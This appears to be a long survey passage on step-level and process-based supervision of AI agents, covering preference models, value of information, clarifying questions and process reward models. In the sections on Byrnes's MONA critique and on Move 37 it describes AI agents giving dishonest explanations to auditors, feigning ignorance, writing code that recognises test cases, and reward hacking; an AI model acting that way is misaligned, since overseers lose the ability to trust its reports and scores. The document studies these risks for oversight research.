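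A designer who doesn't know how people will score might look for an algorithm that works with different scoring schemes. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analyzed COACH for trainers who give the immediate reward, 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, or the advantage. They found that the original algorithm can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, and proved that a modified version converges under all three schemes.

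The modified version adds up later scores, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a myopic learner. The proof for right-or-wrong scores also assumes a score of 1 at every future step, forever. In a task that stops at the goal, an agent could alternate between an approved step forward and an unapproved step back, which is the loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step.

### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

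In many RLHF experiments, people don't score single actions but compare two short clips of behavior and pick the better one. Most algorithms that learn from these choices assume that people prefer the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, which is how much the agent's actions reduced the return it could still have earned. When outcomes involve no chance,

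regret = best possible return from the start of the clip − (reward during the clip + best possible return from its end).

Their example compares two clips of a car speeding toward a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The second clip contains less reward, because the scrape lowers the reward and the first clip leaves out the crash. But the driver in the second clip made the right decisions, and most people would presumably prefer that clip.

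The difference is just as large in take-or-invest, where the best possible return is 4. A clip of the agent taking the 1 point has a reward of 1 and a regret of 4 − (1 + 0) = 3. A clip of it investing has a reward of −1 and a regret of 4 − (−1 + 5) = 0. Both models use the same S-shaped formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)), to turn the difference between two clips into a probability of choosing one. People choose the investing clip about 12% of the time if they judge by reward and about 95% of the time if they judge by regret.

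To see which model describes people's actual choices, Knox and colleagues had participants compare clips of a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants first learned the rules and drove the van themselves. After removing those who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

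Regret predicted people's choices better than reward did, but neither comes close to fully explaining them. The average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for reward, while guessing would give 0.69. This means the regret model gave the clip people chose a typical probability of about 57%, and the reward model about 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to favor the clip that left the van in a better position, which the reward model can't explain.

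This is encouraging for step-level approval, since it suggests that people look past the visible payoff. But these participants knew the rules, had practiced, and could see the whole map. The van task also involved no luck. When luck is involved, a bad decision can lead to a large reward, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge a clip by either its reward or the quality of its decisions, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

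A designer who picks the wrong model can run into positive circuits again. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step toward a goal. Adding 2 to every reward turns that loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. The reward model predicts the same choices between clips of equal length before and after the change, because both clips gain the same amount. The learner therefore can't determine from these choices which version is right. The regret model can distinguish them, because the change affects which actions are best.

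*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by reward. The algorithm then learns approximately the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. An agent can use these values by picking the highest one at each step, so the myopic learner has the right method here. An agent that adds them up can also do well, but if estimation errors push the zeros slightly above zero, it has a reason to keep going in circles.

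It may also be possible to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of getting people to judge by a chosen preference model: showing them the quantities it uses, training them to use it, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. This is perhaps the most useful result of the series for someone designing a rating form, because the designer can partly control what a score means.

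### Seeing results one bet at a time

The van experiment left out luck, the factor on which economists have the most relevant evidence. In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) gave students some money in each round and let them bet any part of it. Each bet had a 2/3 chance of losing and a 1/3 chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet, for an average gain of one sixth of the bet. Some students chose a new bet every round and saw each result. Others chose for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet about half of their money, while the second bet about two thirds.

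The usual explanation is *myopic loss aversion*. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they see more losses when they check their results often. Suppose a loss counts one and a half times as much as a gain, and a bet of 1 has a one-third chance of winning 2.5 and a two-thirds chance of losing the 1. A single bet is then worth 2.5/3 − 1.5 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17, so the person turns it down. Three bets taken together end in a loss only if all three lose, which happens about 30% of the time. The same calculation gives about +0.06 for the three, so the person accepts them.

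Haigh and List (2005) found a larger effect among professional traders in Chicago than among students. But Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2017) used more realistic investments, with real funds and a longer period, and found that showing people combined results didn't make them take more risk. The effect may depend on the artificial setting, although rating an agent's actions one at a time is also rather artificial.

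These people were risking their own money. Someone who rates an agent's bets loses nothing when a bet fails and may feel the loss less. But scoring each result separately forces the rater to look at one bet at a time, which can make the scores misleading even without loss aversion. If the rater presses "good" (+1) after each win and "bad" (−1) after each loss, such a favorable bet averages −1/3, because the scores don't reflect that the wins are larger. A myopic learner would stop betting. A rater who judges the decision rather than the result would approve of all of these bets, including the losing ones.

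A direct test would be to show some raters an agent's bets one at a time, show other raters the same bets in groups of three, and compare the scores.

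## Scoring exploration and information gathering

The students in Gneezy and Potters's experiment knew the odds of every bet, but an agent often doesn't. It may have to take a bet that looks poor to find out whether it's good. A rater can approve of such a bet only by counting the value of what the agent will learn from it.

Researchers use "exploration" to mean two things, and step-level approval affects them differently. The first is trying unusual actions during training to find out which ones score well, like the 10% of actions chosen at random in the take-or-invest game. The overseer doesn't have to approve of these actions, because most of them are bad and the learner needs bad actions to get low scores.

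An agent also explores within a task when it acts to learn something it will use later in the same run, such as where the tax bug is in a web shop's code. The next shop will have a different bug, so even a fully trained agent has to investigate again. A low score for investigating does harm because it teaches the agent to skip that step. Forcing the agent to take random actions during training doesn't fix this. If it is made to run the failing test and the overseer gives that a 3 every time, the agent only becomes more certain that running tests earns a 3.

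### One try of an unknown option

Suppose a run consists of ten tries, and on each one the agent picks option A or option B. A gives 1 point with a known probability of 0.6. B gives 1 point with an unknown probability, which varies from run to run and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One try of B is worth 0.5 points on average, so a rater who looks at single tries always prefers A. An agent that follows this rater earns an average of 6 points per run.

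Now let the agent try B once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch to A for the rest of the run. The first try pays half the time. A success makes high probabilities more likely than low ones, which raises the average for B from 1/2 to 2/3. After a failure, the agent gets 0.6 per try from A. Each later try is therefore worth

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.633,

and the whole run is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.633 = 6.2 points.

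| Tries in the run | Always A | Try B once, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.20 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 63.2 |

Trying B loses 0.1 points immediately but gains 1/30 of a point on every later try, so under this rule exploring scores higher overall if there are at least five tries. An agent that can also give up on B after later failures does slightly better and comes out ahead with only four.

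In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected improvement in later results from learning something before deciding. With nine tries left afterward, the information from trying B once is worth 9 × 1/30 = 0.3. Subtracting the expected immediate loss of 0.1 from trying B instead of A leaves 0.2, which is the difference between 6.2 and 6.0. An overseer who scores by action value already includes this gain when she gives 6.2 to trying B and 6.0 to staying with A, so the agent explores without a bonus for curiosity.

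As with the failing test, the information is useful only if the agent acts on it. If the agent stays with B only a fraction u of the times B succeeds, trying B gains 0.3u and loses 0.1, so the overseer should disapprove unless u is above one third.

An agent can also learn a lot without learning anything valuable. Suppose a third option pays with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, and a free test would reveal which. The test would remove all doubt about the option, but it is worth nothing because the agent will choose A whatever the result.

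*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in assistants that can ask users what an ambiguous question means. Its method, REVOIR, simulates the answers a user might give, estimates how much they would improve the assistant's reply, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The paper compared REVOIR with two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning. With GPT-5.4-mini, those two methods' answers were nearly as correct, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

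### The overseer has to know what the agent doesn't know

To score a try of B, the overseer has to know whether the agent has tried it before. If the agent has seen B fail 18 times out of 20 in this run, another try is a waste, even though it looks exactly like the first.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) that this is a serious obstacle to step-level approval. He imagines an AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to measure distance. The AI learns only from occasional audits, in which a person judges how good its next proposed step looks before anyone carries it out. It proposes buying a copy of a laser safety standard for $225, explaining that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses.

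The purchase makes sense if the AI is uncertain, but the AI may have already worked out the procedure from other things it has read. Training favors whatever text scores best in an audit, so Byrnes sees no reason to assume that the AI's explanation is honest. The auditor can ask whether *she* would be uncertain, but that is a poor guide to what the AI knows, because the AI has the whole history of the project behind it, while she has more time for this step and a lifetime of experience that the AI lacks. Byrnes concludes that training will produce an AI that proposes whatever the auditor thinks might resolve its confusion, which may not be what would resolve it.

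Suppose, for illustration, that an AI that doesn't know the procedure has a 30% chance of making a mistake that costs $3,000 to fix, and that reading the standard removes the risk. Buying the standard then saves an average of $900 if the AI doesn't know the procedure and nothing if it does. If the auditor believes, correctly, that the AI doesn't know the procedure half the time, the average saving is $450 and she always approves the purchase, so the AI also buys the standard when it doesn't need it. After subtracting the standard's $225 price, her approval is still worth $225 per project, two thirds of what a perfectly informed auditor would achieve. If the AI doesn't know the procedure only 20% of the time, the average saving drops to $180, which is less than the price, so she always refuses and the benefit is lost.

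An overseer who knows the averages may still do fairly well when there is only one document to consider. Judging gets harder when the AI could look up thousands of things. Byrnes points out that only the auditor cares about the project, so the auditor must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from 1,000 or even a million similar ones. An AI designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. That could be a great question, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far.

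The argument is part of Byrnes's wider case that this kind of supervision would make AI far less capable. He assumes an AI that learns roughly as a human brain does over a lifetime, and warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

### Finding out what the agent knows

Language models make the problem easier, because most of what a language-model agent learns during a run comes from text it receives in messages, files and command outputs. If ordinary software records all of this text, the overseer can search it for the laser standard or count how often the agent has tried B. The agent's own notes are less reliable, because it may write them to impress the same auditor. Even a complete record leaves out what the model learned during training, which could include the laser standard.

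A quick test can cover some of that. Before approving the purchase, the overseer could ask the agent to calculate the limit for a sample pulse. A correct answer shows that the agent knows the procedure, but a wrong one might mean that it's pretending not to. Myopic training should help here if it works as intended. If the test answer is scored separately for correctness, an agent that cares only about that score gains nothing by feigning ignorance to get a later purchase approved. The overseer needs a way to check the answer, which might mean buying the standard once and reusing it for many tests.

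Asking a model directly can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behavior. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on trivia questions, some of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. But many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent knowledge was only a tendency to answer yes.

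AI-assisted review is another option. Copies of the agent that start from the same record have the same knowledge, though by chance they may think of different things. The overseer could let one copy continue with the laser standard and another without it, then compare the results. Byrnes expects AI-assisted audits to reduce the general problem of steps that humans can't follow, but not to eliminate it. He also says that good enough interpretability, meaning the ability to tell what information a model has by examining its internal workings, would let the overseer check directly whether the AI is uncertain.

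### Evidence that raters dislike questions

The best evidence on how raters treat information gathering comes from clarifying questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether an outfit is right for tonight's event. The chatbot can guess what kind of event it is or ask. Asking takes up the user's time and has no immediate benefit.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because annotators usually compare single replies without seeing the rest of the conversation. An attempted answer can then look more helpful than a question, even when it's wrong or long-winded. A model trained on these choices would learn to favor immediate reward and explore too little. The researchers did find, using an automatic classifier, that more than 23% of 600 requests to a public chatbot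 lacked essential information. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It examined UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from an AI model instead of people, and found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. However, the search counted every kind of question, including ones like "Would you like another example?", and the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways.

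The researchers also trained a small model on these preferences. As training went on, the model agreed less and less with human helpers about when to clarify. Its rate of clarifying didn't fall, but it was under 1% of messages both before and after training, compared with about 3% for the humans. Other models, trained on human ratings, did become less likely to clarify, ask follow-up questions or acknowledge what the user had said. These behaviors became 7% or 12% rarer on average, depending on the training algorithm.

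This evidence is consistent with raters penalizing questions, but none of it isolates that effect. A cleaner experiment would have raters compare the same question with the same direct answer, showing some of them only that turn and others the rest of the conversation too.

### Judging a question by what follows

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) scores a clarifying question by the final answers it leads to. The paper uses trivia questions for which earlier annotators had collected every acceptable answer, and simulates one user for each answer. When the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies according to the answer they have in mind, and the model then gives its final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties,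 so that the model doesn't ask unnecessary questions.

Suppose a question has four meanings. A direct answer can satisfy one user in four, so it scores 0.25. If a clarifying question leads to the right answer for three of the four users, it scores 0.75, even though it contains no answer.

The researchers tested this with three small models. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well a model's answers match the full set of expected ones.

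| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, trained on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Simulated outcomes produced clearly better questions than a reward model trained on single replies. But in this comparison, the reward model only ranked questions against other questions. The result shows that it's bad at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones, but doesn't show whether it scores a direct answer higher than both. Zhang and colleagues present the bias against questions as speculation.

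The scores may also overstate the benefit of asking for clarification. On questions with only one acceptable answer, which supposedly needed no clarification, asking first and training on simulated outcomes raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted. The researchers threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still have given hints.

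Another version of the model could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3. It scored 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random, so choosing when to ask helped only slightly.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer conversations. To score a reply, it had another model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. It then rated the result for task success and engagement, and subtracted a penalty for length. The score estimates the reply's action value, so even a myopic learner could use it.

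One example shows the suspected penalty. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a complete program that also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply first asks what the user wants. An AI judge that rated only immediate helpfulness preferred the program. A test of code correctness gave both replies zero, since the program was wrong and the question contained no code. When the score included two or three simulated future turns, the question scored much higher than the program.

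The researchers also trained models on each kind of score for a document-writing task. Models trained on scores from simulated turns produced better documents, and gave the user less text to read, than models trained on immediate scores. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, training on scores from simulated turns raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

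The training also led to more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But the share of clear questions it failed to answer directly also rose, from about 10% to 28%.

### When asking isn't penalized

People who take part in the exchange themselves don't seem to mind questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before recommending anything. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood. Their reaction was partly warranted, because the recommendations took account of the preferences they had stated.

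Unfortunately, people who had answered the assistant's questions also spent less time reviewing its recommendations, averaging 55 seconds on each compared with 81 seconds for the others. Some recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They were especially likely to miss an error if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Letting raters experience the whole conversation might therefore replace a bias against questions with a bias in favor of the recommendations that follow them.

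Designers can also write scores that favor asking questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a model that answers too early gets −2.0, and one that asks an irrelevant question gets −0.8. A question about some of the missing details earns 0.8, and one that covers all of them earns 1.0. These single-step scores reward exploration without simulation, but they require a list of the missing details, which the auditor in the laser example doesn't have.

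*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for each turn's information gain as well as for the final outcome. The per-turn reward could encourage questions whose answers don't matter, though the outcome reward should limit this.

Training can make a model ask questions much more often. A model in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of all cases. But a model can ask sensible questions and still handle the conversation badly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) therefore scores whole dialogues. It gives 1 point for identifying what the user meant and deducts points for the assistant's words and for pointless questions. It found that models with similar accuracy differed a lot in how efficiently they identified the user's meaning and in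 whether they stopped at the right time.

Sometimes the rater who prefers a direct answer is right. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. An assistant that always asked satisfied about 6 percentage points fewer. In their experiments with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods asked more. If the user can correct a mistake in one line, a quick guess can be the easiest way to find out what she meant.

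## Scoring short-term sacrifices, detours and corrected mistakes

A clarifying question delays the user by a few seconds, and the answer arrives on the next turn. Other useful actions are more disruptive and take longer to show a benefit. If an agent removes the web shop's tangled tax module to rebuild it, the program won't run for the next ten steps, and a reviewer who looks at the second of them sees only a broken shop. To score the action fairly, she has to predict how well the agent will rebuild the module, which is hard if the agent is a better programmer than she is.

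### Move 37

Go experts had the same difficulty in 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. *MONA* recounts that people understood only after the game that the move was brilliant.

An expert who scores a Go move has to imagine the rest of the game, and will naturally imagine it as strong human players would play it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that these players would win 45% of games after move 37 and 50% after a conventional move, while AlphaGo would win 60% after move 37 and 55% after the conventional move. The expert's scores are accurate for human play, but they rank the two moves in the wrong order for AlphaGo. A myopic learner trained on these scores would learn to play the conventional move.

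AlphaGo avoided this because it learned from the results of whole games as well as from records of human play. If a strange move wins more games, training reinforces it, even if nobody understands why it works. This is safe in Go because the rules determine exactly who has won. In most tasks the score is less reliable. *MONA* points out that when an agent earns a high score in a way nobody understands, it may have found a good strategy or a flaw in the scoring, and overseers can't count on being able to tell which. The rebuilt tax module might pass every test because it's better than the old one, or because the agent wrote it to recognize the test orders.

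Move 37 is a single famous move, so it can't show how often raters would misjudge moves of this kind. Mathematics provides better measurements, because a program can check the answers to many problems and written solutions divide fairly naturally into steps.

### How researchers label steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. It learns to do this from examples whose labels come from people or rollouts.

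Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people read a language model's solutions to grade-school math problems and mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers labeled every step before the mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect. A wrong turn was therefore labeled incorrect even if every statement in it was true, and so were the steps that repaired it.

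One of their training methods was myopic. It treated each step as a separate run, generated 96 candidates for the next step and kept the one that the process reward model scored highest. The language model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. It got 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for a similar method that generated 96 whole solutions and kept the best. Choosing step by step evidently reduced accuracy very little here, but the labeled solutions averaged only about six steps, which leaves little room for a detour.

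*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved toward the solution, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems. It picked a correct attempt for 78.2% of them, a strong result at the time.

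These labels also stopped at the first error, partly to limit the labelers' work, since finding the first mistake takes about as much work as deciding whether a solution is correct. The other reason was to make the comparison with final-answer labels fair. Both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and the step labels add only the location of the first error in an incorrect one.

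In an early phase of the project, labelers worked through solutions one step at a time, always continuing from a step they had accepted. They often got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". Approving every step that contains no error can therefore lead to a solution that makes no real progress, which is the opposite problem from penalizing a useful detour.

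Lightman and colleagues compared whole solutions by multiplying their step scores. Suppose a solution with no mistakes has ten steps, and the reward model gives each a 95% chance of being correct. Its score is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. Another solution has a wrong step that scores 0.05, a step that corrects it, and ten good steps. Even if the correction scores 0.95 like the good steps, the solution's score is only 0.95^11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03. The second solution may reach the same correct answer, but it has almost no chance of being chosen.

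### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so much of the later work produces them automatically. A program takes a solution up to some step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the results match the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight completions per step and, in one version, labeled a step correct if at least one completion succeeded. If each completion has a 10% chance of success, the step passes 57% of the time, and at 30% it passes 94% of the time. This rule is lenient toward detours, as long as the model that completes the solution can still reach the right answer from there.

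But Zhang and colleagues also deleted all the steps after the first incorrect one, on the grounds that their validity no longer mattered. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to find the first error with less computation, using binary search. If a completion from the middle of the solution succeeds, the error must be in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half. For a solution with 64 steps and eight completions per step tested, the search needs about 48 completions instead of 512. The method assumes that a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong.

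As Zhang and colleagues explain, rollouts estimate the chance of eventually getting the right answer, while a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct, which is what labelers in the earlier projects were asked. The two can differ because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

The choice of label had opposite effects on two tests. In ProcessBench, a reward model has to find the first error in a solution. In the other test, the reward model picked one of eight solutions to each problem.

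| Source of the labels | Number of samples | Finding the first error (score out of 100) | Correct answers when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of the reward models. Still, the human labels were much better for finding errors but no better for finding right answers. Choosing a step scorer by how well it finds errors may therefore not yield the one that best identifies useful steps.

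### Mistakes that the model corrects

Stopping at the first error did little harm while models rarely recovered from one. But reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often abandon an approach and start again. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects step scorers. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without mistakes and one with mistakes that the model had later corrected. They then had three publicly available scorers judge whether each solution was correct.

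| Scorer | Accuracy on solutions without mistakes | Accuracy on solutions with corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The scorers rejected many solutions that had ended well. To fix this, Yang and colleagues kept labeling steps after the first error. They counted a later step as incorrect if it built on the mistake, and as correct if it fixed the mistake or started a new approach without errors. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, applied these rules, and human checkers agreed with 96.3% of its labels.

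When picking from 64 solutions to each problem, the new scorer chose a correct one for 81.6% of the MATH500 test problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of the older scorers. On the harder 2024 AIME, a US high-school competition, it only tied with the best of them.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the labels after the first error contributed by training another scorer on the same solutions, each cut off at its first error. It got 78.0% on MATH500, while the scorer trained on the full solutions got 79.2%. When they added more shortened solutions to make up for the missing labels, the second scorer also reached 79.2%. On AIME, the scorer trained on full solutions led by only two problems out of 30. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from getting more labels out of each solution.

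The remedy also leaves the mistake itself with a bad score, even though the step that corrects it now gets a good one. If a myopic learner can find the right approach only by trying a wrong one, it would still learn to avoid the wrong approach, and so would never make the correction.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which rollouts give good scores to false steps that the model later corrects. For each successful completion, a language model checked whether a later step explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, the completion counted as a failure for that step. This raised a scorer's average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3, and further cleaning of the labels during training raised it to 57.4. Accuracy in choosing among eight solutions rose less, from 71.5% to 75.9%, which is about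 the same as the 75.8% from taking the most common answer.

Xie and colleagues call the original labels noisy because they think a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who continues the solution. But if the model reliably recovers from a false step, the high score is an accurate action value. The better label depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to show students a sound explanation should lower the false step's score, while someone who wants an agent to keep trying out ideas should often leave it unchanged.

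### Choosing which reasoning to learn from

Step scorers also help to select training data, where long reasoning causes trouble too. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used four existing scorers to each select the best 1,000 of 59,000 pieces of reasoning written by a Gemini model, then trained a smaller model on each selection. The smaller model solved 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems after training on a random selection, but only 13.3% after training on each of two scorers' selections. It solved 33.3% with the largest scorer's selection, matching the result from a set that people had chosen by hand, but the hand-picked set was better on the 2025 AIME and two other tests.

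Zou and colleagues blame the scorers' training. Most scorers were trained on tidy final solutions, while long reasoning contains branches, returns to earlier steps and revised assumptions. When the largest scorer was given only the final solutions that followed the reasoning, its selections led to slightly better results on three of the four tests.

Zou and colleagues' own scorer combines three measures of a step: its similarity to the final solution, its fit with the previous step, and a strong language model's rating of its soundness. They report average gains of 12.1% when the scorer selected training data for smaller models and 4.5% when it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. The first two measures could still penalize detours and corrected mistakes, because a failed approach may have little in common with the final solution and a sudden change of approach may not fit with the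 previous step. They included the third partly to avoid marking down complex but meaningful steps that don't resemble the final solution.

Some newer scorers still penalize the steps that follow the first error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents it as an advantage that its scores drop at the first error and stay low. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) judges the whole solution up to each step, so every step after an error counts as erroneous.

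This matters only if detours are useful, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal numerical states instead of written words. On multiple-choice questions, a model settled on one answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases, and it was 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest. The cases also differed in other ways, so the switching may not have caused all of the improvement.

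By contrast, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that what a reasoning model writes after its first proposed answer mostly confirms that answer, and that better performance came mainly from better first answers. But the study counted everything before that first answer as forward reasoning, which would include any wrong approaches the model had already abandoned.

### Scoring progress, and whose progress

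Setlur and colleagues score each step by how much it changes a helper model's chance of solving the problem, rather than by whether it is true. They note that a model might need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. A false step can earn credit under their scheme, depending on the helper.

Suppose a model is partway through a proof and has two options. It can do a routine calculation, or it can test a guess that turns out to be false. A solver that sees why the guess fails discovers the right method and then succeeds 70% of the time. A solver that doesn't see it builds on the false guess and succeeds 10% of the time. If the helper sees the problem with probability p, its chance of success after the guess is

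0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

Two of the helpers in the table have a 40% chance of success before the step and 50% after the routine calculation. They differ only in how often they identify why the guess fails. The third can solve the problem from any starting point.

| Helper | Success after the guess | Credit for the guess | Credit for the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the problem 25% of the time | 25% | −15 points | +10 points |
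| Sees the problem 90% of the time | 64% | +24 points | +10 points |
| Solves almost everything | 99% | 0 | 0 |

The guess earns positive credit if p is above one half, and more credit than the calculation if p is above two thirds. A scorer that looks for the first error would mark the guess wrong in all three cases.

The second helper's credit could also mislead the learner. If the learner sees the problem only 25% of the time, it should do the calculation for now. Setlur and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the helper's credit by a weight α and adding it to the learner's own chance of success. The guess then scores 0.25 + 0.24α and the calculation scores 0.50 + 0.10α, so the guess wins only if α is above about 1.8. Their analysis shows that a good helper has to distinguish between the learner's possible steps without disagreeing too strongly with the learner about which are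 better.

The helper can be weaker than the model being trained. When Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the original 2-billion-parameter model was the best helper for both, even though both soon outperformed it. Useful steps also earned credit in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which isn't possible when only the final answer is rewarded. With a step-by-step search, the trained models solved many problems that the original models had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

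In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used progress to label training examples for a judge, a model that reasons about each step before giving a verdict. They point out that an ordinary rollout label treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, because some completions succeed after either. Labels based on progress raised the ProcessBench score of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 53.8 to 61.9, but made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

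A judge that detects errors better may still penalize useful detours. Its instructions ask whether a step contains any explicit errors, so it may reject a guess that is false but useful. Xiong and colleagues also used the judge while a model was solving problems. The judge discarded each step it considered bad, and the model tried again from the same point, up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 73.3% to 78.3%, so discarding most of those steps probably did no harm on these problems. But the model never sees a discarded step again, so it can't learn from why the step failed.

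Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models that reason at length. Such models often produce more than 150 steps per solution when a program splits the text at blank lines. Labeling the much shorter solutions in their study took about 14 days on eight graphics processors.

### What leading reasoning models use

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. It didn't use a learned reward model to score reasoning steps or outcomes, because it had found that such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

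The training method generates 16 solutions to each problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 solutions are correct and the format is always right, every part of a correct solution gets about +1.73 and every part of an incorrect one gets about −0.58. A wrong turn that the model corrects therefore gets the same credit as the rest of the solution, and so does a pointless remark. Only averaging over many solutions can separate the two.

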